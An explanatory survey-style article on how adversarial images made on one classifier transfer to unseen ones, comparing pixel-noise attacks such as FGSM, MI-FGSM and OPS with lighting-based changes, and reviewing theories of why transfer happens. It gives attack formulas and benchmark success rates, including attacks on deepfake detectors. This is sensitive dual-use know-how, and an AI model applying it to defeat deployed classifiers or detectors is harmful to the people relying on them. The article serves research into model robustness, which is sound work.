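# Adversarial examples that fool unseen classifiers, and whether changes of light transfer better than pixel noise

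## What it means for an adversarial example to transfer

An adversarial example is an input to a machine learning model, most often an image, that someone has altered so that the model misclassifies it while people still see the original content. The attacker normally computes the alteration using one model's weights. Other models not used in the computation often misclassify the same altered image. Researchers call this transfer, or transferability. It matters for security because an attacker without access to a deployed system's weights can build examples on a freely available model and try them on the deployed system. Transfer also suggests that separately trained networks share some faults.

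Most studies of transfer use faint, noise-like changes in which each pixel can vary independently within a tight limit. Fewer studies change the light instead, by relighting a scene, darkening part of a photograph or shining a lamp at an object. One view is that smooth changes of light transfer better because they don't depend on the fine details of one model. Another is that pixel attacks designed for transfer do better, and a third is that nobody has compared the two on equal terms. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as transfer and how to measure it.

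### The classifier, its loss and the two models

An image classifier f takes an image x, represented as a long list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network gives a probability to every label, and f picks the label with the highest. The loss, L(f(x), y), measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. It is usually cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

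*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines an adversarial example as an image x′ within a distance ε, the attack's budget, of an image x, where the classifier f gives x its correct label y but f(x′) ≠ y. This attack is untargeted, because any wrong label will do. A targeted attack needs one chosen wrong label, which makes it much harder to transfer between models. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that targeted examples from the methods of the time almost never kept their chosen label on a second network. Success rates normally refer to untargeted attacks unless stated otherwise.

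The source model is the model the attacker uses to compute the adversarial example. An unseen model is one that researchers test the example on but that played no part in making it. Many papers call the source model the "surrogate" or "substitute" and the unseen model the "victim". "Target" is best avoided because some papers use it for the source model and others for the unseen model, and in a targeted attack it also means the wrong label the attacker chose.

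### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient, which shows the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. In a query attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model but can send it images, read its outputs and adjust the images accordingly, often many times. Some query attacks use the model's scores for each label, and others use only the final label. A transfer attack computes its examples on a source model and applies them to the unseen model without any feedback. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, ranks this lack of interaction as the hardest setting for an attacker.

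The term "black-box" covers both query attacks and transfer attacks, which causes confusion in the literature on light-based attacks. Papers there often report a "black-box" success rate for a search that queried the same model it went on to fool. That rate measures how easily the search defeats that model and does not show whether a different model would fail on the same image.

Some attacks combine a source model with queries to the target, and Suya and colleagues call these hybrid attacks. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent synthetic inputs to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind and trained a local network on the labels it returned. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they then computed on the local network. These examples did transfer, but from a source model fitted to MetaMind's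 labels. Success rates for hybrid attacks should not be compared directly with those for pure transfer attacks.

### Limits on the change, and two basic attacks

Without a limit the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace a dog with a car. For pixel attacks the limit is usually a norm of the difference δ = x′ − x:

- The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, allows every pixel value to change by at most ε.
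- The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly move.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, use a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel value, or eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255, and a Euclidean limit of 5 with pixel values between 0 and 1. The two limits are not equivalent. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a Euclidean distance of 5 is a root-mean-square change of about 3.3 steps, while an attack that moves every value by the full eight steps reaches a distance of about 12. Wang and colleagues allow a maximum of 16/255, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues.

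The simplest attack under the maximum norm comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take a linear model with one weight per pixel. Changing the image by δ changes the output by w · δ, and under a maximum limit the largest possible change comes from moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the output moves by εmn. So a change that is invisible at any single pixel can add up to a large one when n is in the tens of thousands. A deep network is not linear, but over a short distance its gradient can stand in for the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

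x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

It needs a single gradient computation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied the same step repeatedly with a small step size α:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)))

Here Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid pixel range after every step. Kurakin and colleagues named this the basic iterative method, though most later papers use the name I-FGSM. The method recomputes the gradient at each step, so it follows the source model's loss far more closely than one large step can.

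That closeness can reduce transfer. Wang and colleagues made examples on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with both attacks at the 16/255 limit. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 itself on 49.2% of images, and I-FGSM on 99.6%. But on VGG-16, an older convolutional network that neither attack had used, FGSM succeeded more often, at 54.6% against 36.5% for I-FGSM. On a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, the figures were 11.9% and 7.5%. White-box strength is evidently a poor guide to transfer. Plain I-FGSM also doesn't show the best that pixel attacks can do, since researchers have built many variants specifically to transfer.

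### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that a given model misclassifies. Papers usually report it as a matrix with source models in the rows and tested models in the columns. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 images and three models.

| Examples made on | Wrong on A | Wrong on B | Wrong on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 40% | 46% |
| B | 35% | 99% | 44% |
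| C | 30% | 38% | 97% |
| No attack (original images) | 5% | 10% | 28% |

The diagonal holds white-box results, and an average that includes them overstates transfer. The other cells are the transfer rates. In the top row, C misclassifies 46% of the examples made on A, and B misclassifies 40%. But C also misclassified 280 of the original images, and the order reverses if we count only images that the unseen model first classified correctly. Assuming the images that were originally misclassified stay that way, the attack made C misclassify 460 − 280 = 180 of the 720 images it had classified correctly, or 25%. The same calculation for B gives 300 out of 900, or 33%.

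*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) contains the first published transfer matrix, which covered six small models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Examples made on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units did not raise the error of one heavily regularised linear classifier, which was 21.1% on those examples and 21.2% on the unaltered digits. The same examples did transfer to a more lightly regularised linear classifier, raising its error from 6.7% to 28.9%.

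The standard remedy is to start only from images that every model in the study classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues did this with 100 images and five networks, and Li and colleagues with 5,000 images and ten networks. This probably favours easy images, but it removes the errors that existed before the attack. Li and colleagues still prefer to report the accuracy that remains under attack, because otherwise adding a new model later would mean filtering the images again. Liu and colleagues also report accuracy, so a low number in their matrix means good transfer. Accuracy was 11% for examples made on ResNet-152 and tested on GoogLeNet, which is a success rate of 89%. Transfer can differ by direction, as examples made on GoogLeNet and tested on ResNet-152 left accuracy at 39%, a success rate of 61%.

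Definitions of success also vary. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) formally defines an example as transferred when the unseen model's prediction changes, whatever the true label. Under that rule, an altered image that corrects a model's mistake counts as a success. For images that pass through a camera, Kurakin and colleagues use a destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that stop fooling the model after being printed and photographed. They count only images whose originals the model classified correctly. Resizing and cropping also affect results slightly. Li and colleagues found that restoring each model's normal resizing and cropping, which many earlier evaluations had left out, raised average accuracy under I-FGSM from 86.16% to 87.79%.

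### How researchers found transfer

Szegedy and colleagues used a slow optimiser to find the smallest Euclidean change that would move an image to a chosen wrong label. To test whether the resulting examples were specific to one training run, they split the MNIST training images into two halves with no image in common, trained two networks on one half and a third on the other, and tested each network on examples made for the others. Examples made on one of the first two networks produced an error of 26.2% on the other, but only 5.9% on the third, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they scaled the changes up from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the errors rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that strength still gave under 3%. Examples therefore transferred between networks that shared no training data, but much more often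 when the changes were larger.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, which made such examples quick to compute, and noticed that different models often assigned them the *same* wrong label. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow then tested transfer beyond neural networks. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the digit images computed on a logistic regression model, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the most resistant, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%, the highest on examples made on a neural network. These rates don't all reflect changes of the same size, however, because the attack on decision trees altered the images far less than the other attacks did, and the researchers had no way to match them.

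The same team attacked a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, again with a local model trained on queried labels, and reached a misclassification rate of 96.19% after 800 queries. The service had classified 92.17% of ordinary test digits correctly, so its existing errors explain little of this result. A larger factor was the size of the changes, which could reach 0.3 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 1, nearly ten times the 8/255 now common for photographs. Changes this large were tolerable only because the digits are almost pure black and white. Liu and colleagues extended transfer to full-size photographs and to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose training data they did not know. Their changes were also large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 steps out of 255, and examples with changes below 2 steps transferred poorly.

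### Changes of light, and how to control for them

An illumination-based perturbation changes the light in a scene, or the lightness of an image, through a few parameters or a physical light source. There are three kinds:

- **Light in a rendered or reconstructed scene.** The attacker has a three-dimensional model of an object or face, changes the light falling on it and renders a new image, often describing that light with spherical harmonics, a set of smooth functions on a sphere.
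- **Lightness edits to a photograph.** These need no geometry. The attacker brightens or darkens the existing pixels, usually through a smooth curve or map.
- **Real light on an object.** A lamp, projector, laser or shadow falls on a physical thing, and a camera records the result.

Pixel norms measure all of these poorly. If pixel values scale with the light, a lamp 10% brighter moves a pixel from 200 to 220, well outside an 8/255 budget, though most people would hardly notice. Many light attacks are therefore unrestricted, meaning they don't hold pixel changes to a small limit and instead rely on the result looking natural. Researchers often measure how much an image has changed with LPIPS, which compares two images using a neural network's internal features and gives lower values to images that look more alike. It penalizes smooth changes less than a pixel norm does, but it is still a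 network's estimate of what people see.

Strong or odd lighting can cause errors even when no attacker chose it. The random-light control accounts for this by applying the same amount of lighting change, chosen at random, to the same images. Szegedy and colleagues used random noise as the same kind of control in their experiments. If an attack's chosen lighting makes an unseen model fail on 40% of images and random lighting of equal strength makes it fail on 30%, only the ten-percentage-point difference comes from the attacker's choice, and only that difference is evidence that anything computed on the source model has transferred.

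## Why an error found on one model recurs on another

Two networks trained on different images end up with different weights, so they need not make the same mistakes. When a perturbation computed on one also fools the other, the two must have something in common. Researchers have looked for it in the models' gradients, the position of their decision boundaries, the cues they learn from the data and the way they store features. Most of this work used pixel noise, so applying its findings to changes of light is an inference.

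### Gradients that point the same way

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measure transfer by the unseen model's loss on the altered image. Write gᵤ for the gradient of the unseen model's loss at image x, and gₛ for the source model's. For a small change δ, the unseen model's loss changes by about

δ · gᵤ

The attacker doesn't know gᵤ and has to choose δ from gₛ. With a Euclidean budget ε, the best choice for the source model is a step of length ε along gₛ. The unseen model's loss then changes by about

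ε ‖gᵤ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the unseen model would get ε ‖gᵤ‖, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives transfer. At a cosine of 0.1 a tenth survives. If the cosine is negative, the attack makes the unseen model more confident in the right answer. Under a maximum limit per pixel, what counts is whether the two gradients have the same sign at each pixel, with more weight on the pixels where gᵤ is large.

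The formula also contains the size of gᵤ, which does not depend on the source. Some models have a steep loss, which makes them easy to fool with examples made on any source. Demontis and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. For each kind that they could attack by gradient, the more strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. They trained the source and unseen models on separate sets of 5,900 images and found that attacks transferred better when the source's gradients were more closely aligned with the unseen model's.

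They add a third factor, which is how much the source model's loss surface would change if someone retrained the model on fresh data. If an attack climbs to a peak that exists only on one trained model, the gain doesn't transfer to others. This may be why I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Many attacks designed for transfer average gradients to avoid such peaks.

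None of this explains why the gradients of separately trained models align. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained on the same task learn similar, nearly linear functions. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) summarises their view that adversarial examples fill continuous stretches along a direction, so a perturbation in the right direction transfers even if its exact end point is wrong.

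### What changes when the attacker controls only the light

Suppose a lighting attack has k parameters, such as the strength and position of a lamp, collected in a vector p. For small changes the image moves by δ ≈ Jp, where J is a matrix with a row for each pixel and a column for each parameter. Each entry of J is the amount by which one pixel changes when one parameter rises by one unit. The unseen model's loss then changes by about

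(Jp) · gᵤ = p · (Jᵀgᵤ)

The vector Jᵀgᵤ has only k entries. Each entry sums the gradient over all pixels, weighting each pixel by how strongly the corresponding parameter affects it. The attacker chooses p using Jᵀgₛ, the same vector computed for the source model. For the attack to transfer, these two vectors must agree, but the full gradients can otherwise differ.

A made-up example with four pixels shows how much the two kinds of agreement can differ. The only parameter is brightness, which raises all four pixels equally, so Jᵀg is the sum of the gradient's entries. The source gradient is (1, 1, 2, −2), whose entries sum to 2, so the attacker brightens the image. Both attacks below have a Euclidean length of 1.

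| Unseen gradient | Cosine with source gradient | Sum of entries | Loss change under pixel attack | Loss change under brightness attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −2, 2) | −0.6 | 2 | −1.9 | +1.0 |
| (−1, −1, 2, −2) | +0.6 | −2 | +1.9 | −1.0 |

The pixel attack backfires on the first unseen model and the brightness attack works, but the results are reversed on the second. Having few parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer. With a single parameter, each model's projected gradient is a single number, and the gradients of two unrelated models would have the same sign about half the time by chance.

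Changes of light would have an advantage over pixel noise if the part of the gradient that models share is smooth and the part they don't share is fine-grained. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an image has 10,000 pixels and that each model's gradient is a small constant, common to both models, plus independent noise ten times as large at every pixel. The cosine between the full gradients is only about 0.01. But brightening changes every pixel equally, so its effect depends on the sum of the gradient's entries. In that sum the noise mostly cancels, and the common part is about ten times larger than the noise that remains. For changes of equal Euclidean length, brightening then raises the unseen model's loss about ten times as much as the pixel attack does, although the pixel attack is about ten times stronger on the source model.

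The argument that changes of light transfer better than pixel noise depends on an empirical claim, that different models share the coarse part of the gradient. If they instead share fine detail, such as a response to edges or fur, summing the gradient over large areas removes what they have in common, and whether a change in brightness fools another model is left to chance.

To fool a model, a change of light must also affect the model's loss. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) formalises this with the "adversarially viable" subspace, a set of allowed directions that overlaps noticeably with the model's gradient. If the overlap is zero, no change within those directions brings the image closer to an error. A random set of k directions among d pixel values typically captures about √(k/d) of the gradient's length. For nine parameters and a colour image of 224 by 224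 pixels, that is 0.8%.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) found experimentally that, with a Euclidean limit ε on the change and k random directions in an image of d dimensions, success depends almost entirely on ε√(k/d). By that rule, an attack using nine random directions would need a limit about 130 times larger than an attack on all pixels to succeed as often. Lighting directions aren't random, and a classifier may be far more or less sensitive to them than this suggests. Still, an attack with only a few controls probably needs much larger pixel changes, which is one reason lighting attacks tend to do worse than pixel attacks under the same limit.

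### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Many directions besides the gradient may also lead to an error. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted them in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* by looking, for each image, for as many mutually perpendicular changes as possible that stay within the same budget ε and raise the source model's loss enough to cause a mistake. To first order, each change needs a cosine of at least α with the gradient, where α is the required rise in loss divided by ε times the gradient's length. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so there can be at most 1/α² such changes. A larger budget or a steeper loss lowers α and raises this limit.

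On two fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits, with changes limited to a Euclidean length of 5, they found an average of 44.28 such directions on the source model, of which 24.87 also fooled the unseen model. By the formula, each of 44 directions has a cosine of about 0.15 with the gradient, so a change can be nearly perpendicular to the gradient and still work. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the source model 99% of the time and the unseen model 89% of the time.

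The result was much weaker for convolutional networks, with 15.18 directions on the source and only 2.24 that transferred. So the often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions describes small, fully connected networks on digits, under a large budget. It also doesn't show whether smooth directions are over-represented among the shared ones, as a lighting attack would need them to be.

A second measurement in the same work is more relevant to changes of light. Tramèr and colleagues moved away from each image in a straight line until a model's classification changed, then compared the locations of these boundaries across models. They tried adversarial directions, random directions, and directions towards the nearest image of another class. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either. In the adversarial direction, one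 network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and a second network's boundary was within 0.32 of the first. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap to only 0.63, so a perturbation of length 5 was more than long enough to cross both boundaries.

If the models' decision boundaries are also this close together in ordinary directions, a lighting change strong enough to fool one model will probably fool another if made slightly stronger. This would also be true of strong lighting changes that nobody optimised, so an attack should do little better on the unseen model than the random-light control.

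### Cues that many models learn

Decision boundaries lie close together partly because models learn the same cues from similar data. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with a perturbation that used no source model. They took the difference between the average handwritten 3 and the average 7, and shifted each digit along it towards the other class. After a shift of length 4, the correct answer was still obvious to a person, with at most a faint ghost of the other digit. The shift cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39%, of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. An average digit is a blurry shape, so a fairly smooth change can fool very different models. However, this change worked because it resembled the other class, which a change of light need not do.

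Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed more broadly that models rely on patterns that predict the label well but break under tiny changes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe the experiment usually cited to support this. Researchers perturb each training image towards a wrong label, relabel it with that label, and train a new network on the result. The network then classifies ordinary images correctly, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. If separate models all learn from that information, they will share the weakness.

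However, adversarial examples can fail to transfer between two accurate, vulnerable models if the models learn different cues. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by adding an artificial cue to their images of 3s and 7s. The two centre pixels had the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3. A linear model can't use this cue because neither pixel alone indicates the digit, but a quadratic model can identify the digit by multiplying the two. Before the change, adversarial examples transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbation that fooled one didn't fool the other.

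This account predicts that changes of light will transfer only between models that have learned the same lighting cue, such as photographs of one class usually being darker than those of another. Training on randomly brightened images should weaken such a cue. Pixel noise can exploit any shared cue, including very fine textures, so on this account it has more ways to transfer.

### Crowded representations

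One possible cause examined in recent work is superposition, in which a network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The directions that represent them then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can nudge many features together so that it adds up in favor of one wrong class.

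Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether this could explain transfer. In their synthetic task, each input holds separate evidence for several classes, and the right label is the class with the most evidence. A small network had to pass this evidence through fewer dimensions than there were classes. Perturbations found by an ordinary gradient attack closely matched those predicted from the geometry, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

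They then varied how strongly the inputs for different classes occurred together, and tested attacks between networks trained from different random starts. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. When the links ran through all the classes, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Rotating the arrangement doesn't change the best attack, which depends only on the angles between features. Networks with quite different weights can therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks.

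This clearly shows that the structure of the data can control transfer, but Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer only in a synthetic toy task. They also found the predicted pattern of attacks in vision transformers trained on small photographs. The pattern was strong when they forced ten classes through two dimensions (correlation 0.89) and weak when they allowed ten dimensions (0.16). They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

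Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they could raise or lower vulnerability by changing the amount of superposition. They had no way to do this in ResNet18, a convolutional network, and could show only that versions trained to resist attacks appeared to have less superposition, judged by how well a second network could break their activations into separate features. They did not test whether adversarial examples transfer between models.

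Superposition probably explains errors from pixel noise better than errors from lighting changes. Exploiting superposition means nudging many unrelated features by precise amounts, which requires nearly independent control of the pixels. Changing the lighting doesn't give that control, so a lighting change that fools a classifier more likely shifts a few features by a large amount.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

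Experiments on toy tasks and digits can't show which shared properties matter most in realistic networks. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) varied those properties systematically in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that label a face image as real or manipulated. The detectors combined six backbones (the network designs that do most of the processing), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of manipulated training images. For each attack, they used every detector in turn as the source and tested the other 59, giving 3,540 ordered pairs of source and unseen model. They changed each pixel value in 2,000 manipulated images by at most 8/255, and counted a success only if the unseen detector had recognised the unperturbed image as fake.

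The AutoAttack method runs several standard attacks on the image as it is. CW-EOT computes each step over random small rotations, shifts, rescalings and added noise, so that the perturbation keeps working when the image changes slightly. Both attacks fooled the detector they were built on more than 99% of the time. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded on 7.21% of images on average and CW-EOT on 19.52%.

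To separate the effects, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that shared one property with pairs that didn't, holding the other properties fixed. The table gives the rise in success rate in percentage points.

| Property shared by source and unseen detector | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Same training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
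| Same family (convolutional or transformer), different backbone | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight effects are statistically significant, but their ranking depends on the attack. AutoAttack's transfer depended most on whether the two detectors shared a backbone, while CW-EOT's depended more on whether they shared training data. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone produces similar local sensitivities and that shared data produce similar representations or fragile cues. That would fit both the gradient and shared-cue accounts, but they measured neither gradients nor representations and trained each detector only once.

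CW-EOT's random transformations make the attack depend less on the source model's fine detail. Smooth changes of light might do the same, depending less on the backbone and more on the data, but the study included no lighting attack. CW-EOT also uses a different loss, with a margin that keeps pushing the example after it is misclassified, so the transformations may not fully explain its transfer.

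When the researchers picked the most effective perturbation from either attack for each image, the success rate rose above the averages to 64.48%. They used only source models that had a different backbone from the unseen detector and lacked its full set of manipulated training images. An attacker couldn't count on that rate without feedback, because finding out which perturbation works requires testing. Still, the higher rate shows that a poor result from one source model is weak evidence that an attack can't transfer, whether the attack changes light or adds noise.

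### Whether low frequencies transfer better

Comparing low-frequency and high-frequency changes tests more directly whether the shared part of the gradient is smooth. A low-frequency change varies slowly across the image, as soft light does, while a high-frequency change varies sharply from one pixel to the next. Most lighting changes are largely low-frequency, apart from sharp shadow edges and highlights.

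Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Transfer Attack* that ordinary pixel attacks exploit high-frequency patterns specific to one architecture. Their attack instead uses the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The encoder compresses a photograph into a smaller code, the attack changes the code to raise the source model's loss, and the decoder turns the changed code back into an image. Small changes in the code mostly decode into smooth changes in the image, and the attack blurs the change to the code every ten steps to keep them smooth.

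The attack did well on undefended models, but not all of them. The table compares it with P2FA, the pixel-based method with the best overall average in their tests when ResNet-50 was the source. The rates are averages over the unseen models in each group, calculated from their results.

| Unseen models, with ResNet-50 as source | Latent attack | P2FA |
|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks | 90.9% | 94.5% |
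| Four transformers | 86.5% | 68.1% |

The smoother latent attack was slightly worse against other convolutional networks. Its advantage came from attacking transformers, which differ most from the source model. The pattern was the same when the source was the deeper ResNet-152, but when the source was VGG-16, the attack beat every comparison method against both convolutional networks and transformers. It also gained up to 34.3 percentage points against defences that clean the image before classifying it. Low-frequency changes therefore seem to help against some undefended models as well as defended ones, mostly when the source and unseen models have different designs.

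Smoothness may not fully explain the transfer. Shaar and colleagues also averaged each step over random resizing and cropping, which can improve transfer by itself, and ran 150 steps, while the comparison methods kept their own recommended settings. They penalized changes above 16/255 per pixel value but did not forbid them. The attacker could also adjust a whole coded image, which allows far more freedom than a few lighting parameters. The result makes it more plausible that different architectures share weaknesses to smooth changes, but it leaves open whether these include the few smooth changes that light can produce.

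## The case for pixel perturbations designed to transfer

In tests by Wang and colleagues, plain I-FGSM fooled a vision transformer on only 7.5% of images. A newer pixel attack called OPS fooled it on 90.6%, with the same source model and limit of 16/255 per pixel value. I-FGSM's low success rate therefore seems to come from how it searches for a perturbation, which makes that rate poor evidence against pixel noise in general.

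Researchers usually call the problem overfitting. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (2026) gives the common explanation that naive repeated steps can fit the perturbation too closely to the source model. The attack then does poorly on unseen models, much as a network that has memorised its training images does poorly on a test set. Most of the remedies are adapted from methods long used to reduce overfitting when training networks.

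### Steadier gradients

One widely used remedy is momentum. MI-FGSM keeps a running total g of the gradients from all the steps so far, and moves each pixel by the sign of that total:

g₀ = 0,  gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Dividing by it gives every step's gradient the same weight, however steep the loss is there. The decay factor μ controls how fast old gradients fade, and at the usual setting of 1 they don't fade.

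Suppose one pixel's normalised gradient over five steps is +3, +2, −1, +2 and −1, in arbitrary units. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, up, down, up and down, a net change of one step up. MI-FGSM follows the sign of the running total, which is 3, 5, 4, 6 and 5, so the pixel moves up all five times. The two negative gradients may reflect a quirk of the source model at those points, and under MI-FGSM the earlier positive gradients outweigh them.

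Variance tuning averages over nearby images as well as over past steps. It defines the gradient variance at x as

V(x) = mean of ∇L(f(x′), y) over random x′ near x, minus ∇L(f(x), y)

and adds V(xₜ) to the ordinary gradient before normalising. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, the gradient at xₜ cancels out and leaves the mean over the neighbourhood. The attack then moves in a direction that raises the loss around the image as well as at the image itself. It pays for this with one more gradient computation for every neighbour it samples.

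### Gradients from altered copies

Another family of attacks alters the image before the source model sees it. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) writes their shared objective as

maximise over δ: the mean over T of L(f(T(x + δ)), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where T is a random alteration. At each step the attack alters the current image, computes the loss on the altered copy, and traces the gradient back through the alteration to the original pixels. It then discards the copy and keeps only the updated perturbation δ. The perturbation has to work on many versions of the image, so it can't rely on exactly how the source model reads one of them.

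The diverse inputs method, DIM, resizes the image to a random size with a set probability and pads it back to a fixed size. The translation-invariant method, TIM, approximates the mean gradient over many shifted copies of the image by blurring a single gradient, which is faster than computing a gradient for every copy. This works because shifting an image by a few pixels shifts its gradient by roughly the same amount. The scale-invariant method, SIM, uses copies of different brightness, made by multiplying the image's pixel values by different factors.

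### Flat regions of the loss

PGN and MEF search for a perturbation in a broad region where the loss stays high, because a narrow peak may exist only on the source model. Fan, Li and colleagues call the link between flatness and transfer "a prevailing belief" in *Transferability Bound Theory*, so the benchmark results support these methods better than the theory does.

PGN penalises a steep gradient. The simplest objective of this kind is L(x′) − λ‖∇L(x′)‖, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating the penalty would need second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network, but a finite difference avoids them. Let v be the direction of the gradient, with length 1, and let h be a small distance. The gradient of the penalised loss is then about

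(1 − λ/h) ∇L(x′) + (λ/h) ∇L(x′ − hv)

When λ is smaller than h, this is a weighted average of the gradient at the current image and the gradient a little way back down the slope. So in practice, penalising steepness averages nearby gradients, as variance tuning does.

MEF is more pessimistic. It looks for an image x′ whose whole neighbourhood has a high loss, by solving a problem of the form

maximise over x′: the minimum over small n of L(f(x′ + n), y)

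The attack finds the small change n that moves x′ to the weakest nearby point, then raises the loss there. Finding n exactly at every step would take too much computation, so MEF samples points to approximate the worst neighbourhood and reuses gradients it has already computed.

### Many models from one, and several at once

OPS, short for operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimization, comes from Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*. They point out that altering the input and then applying the source model f amounts to applying a slightly different model. An attacker with one network can therefore imitate a crowd of them. Each step of OPS runs as follows:

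1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Draw Nₑ random noise patterns, of several different strengths, and add each to the image.
3. For each noisy image, draw Nₚ operators and apply them. An operator is a chain of one or more basic alterations, which include ordinary training augmentations, DIM's resizing and padding, and SIM's scaling of pixel values.
4. Average all Nₑ × Nₚ + 1 gradients and pass the result to the momentum update of MI-FGSM.

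The amount of computation depends heavily on the settings. Guo and colleagues tried values up to 30 for both Nₑ and Nₚ. With both at 30, ten steps take 9,010 gradient computations, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than their method. They claim that the unseen models lie in a "neighbourhood" of the source model, but they measure the distance between two models by the difference in their average loss. By that measure, two models with the same average loss are at distance zero, even if they make entirely different mistakes, so the argument doesn't explain why altered copies of one model should stand in for a model of another design.

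An attacker with several networks can also attack them together. Liu and colleagues averaged the models' predicted probabilities, and later attacks average the raw scores behind those probabilities or the losses. With equal weights on K models, the last version maximises

(1/K) · [L(f₁(x′), y) + … + L(f_K(x′), y)]

A direction that raises only one model's loss adds little to this sum. Some recent ensemble attacks also vary each source model. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025), for example, adds randomness to how the models process an image.

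### One benchmark for all of them

Wang and colleagues published their benchmark in February 2026. They resized 1,000 images in the style of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, to 224 by 224 pixels and ran dozens of attacks on them. The source model was ResNet-50 unless an attack needed a different one, and the untargeted attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255. They tested the resulting images on four convolutional networks and four transformers, all trained without defences. DIM, TIM, SIM and OPS all include momentum, so their gain over the MI-FGSM column shows what the altered copies add. The table gives success rates in percent.

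| Tested model | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Variance tuning | DIM | TIM | SIM | PGN | MEF | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| VGG-16 | 36.5 | 57.9 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 57.9 | 70.2 | 88.7 | 95.3 | 98.8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6 | 53.4 | 66.9 | 66.2 | 46.9 | 64.4 | 86.3 | 94.1 | 98.6 |
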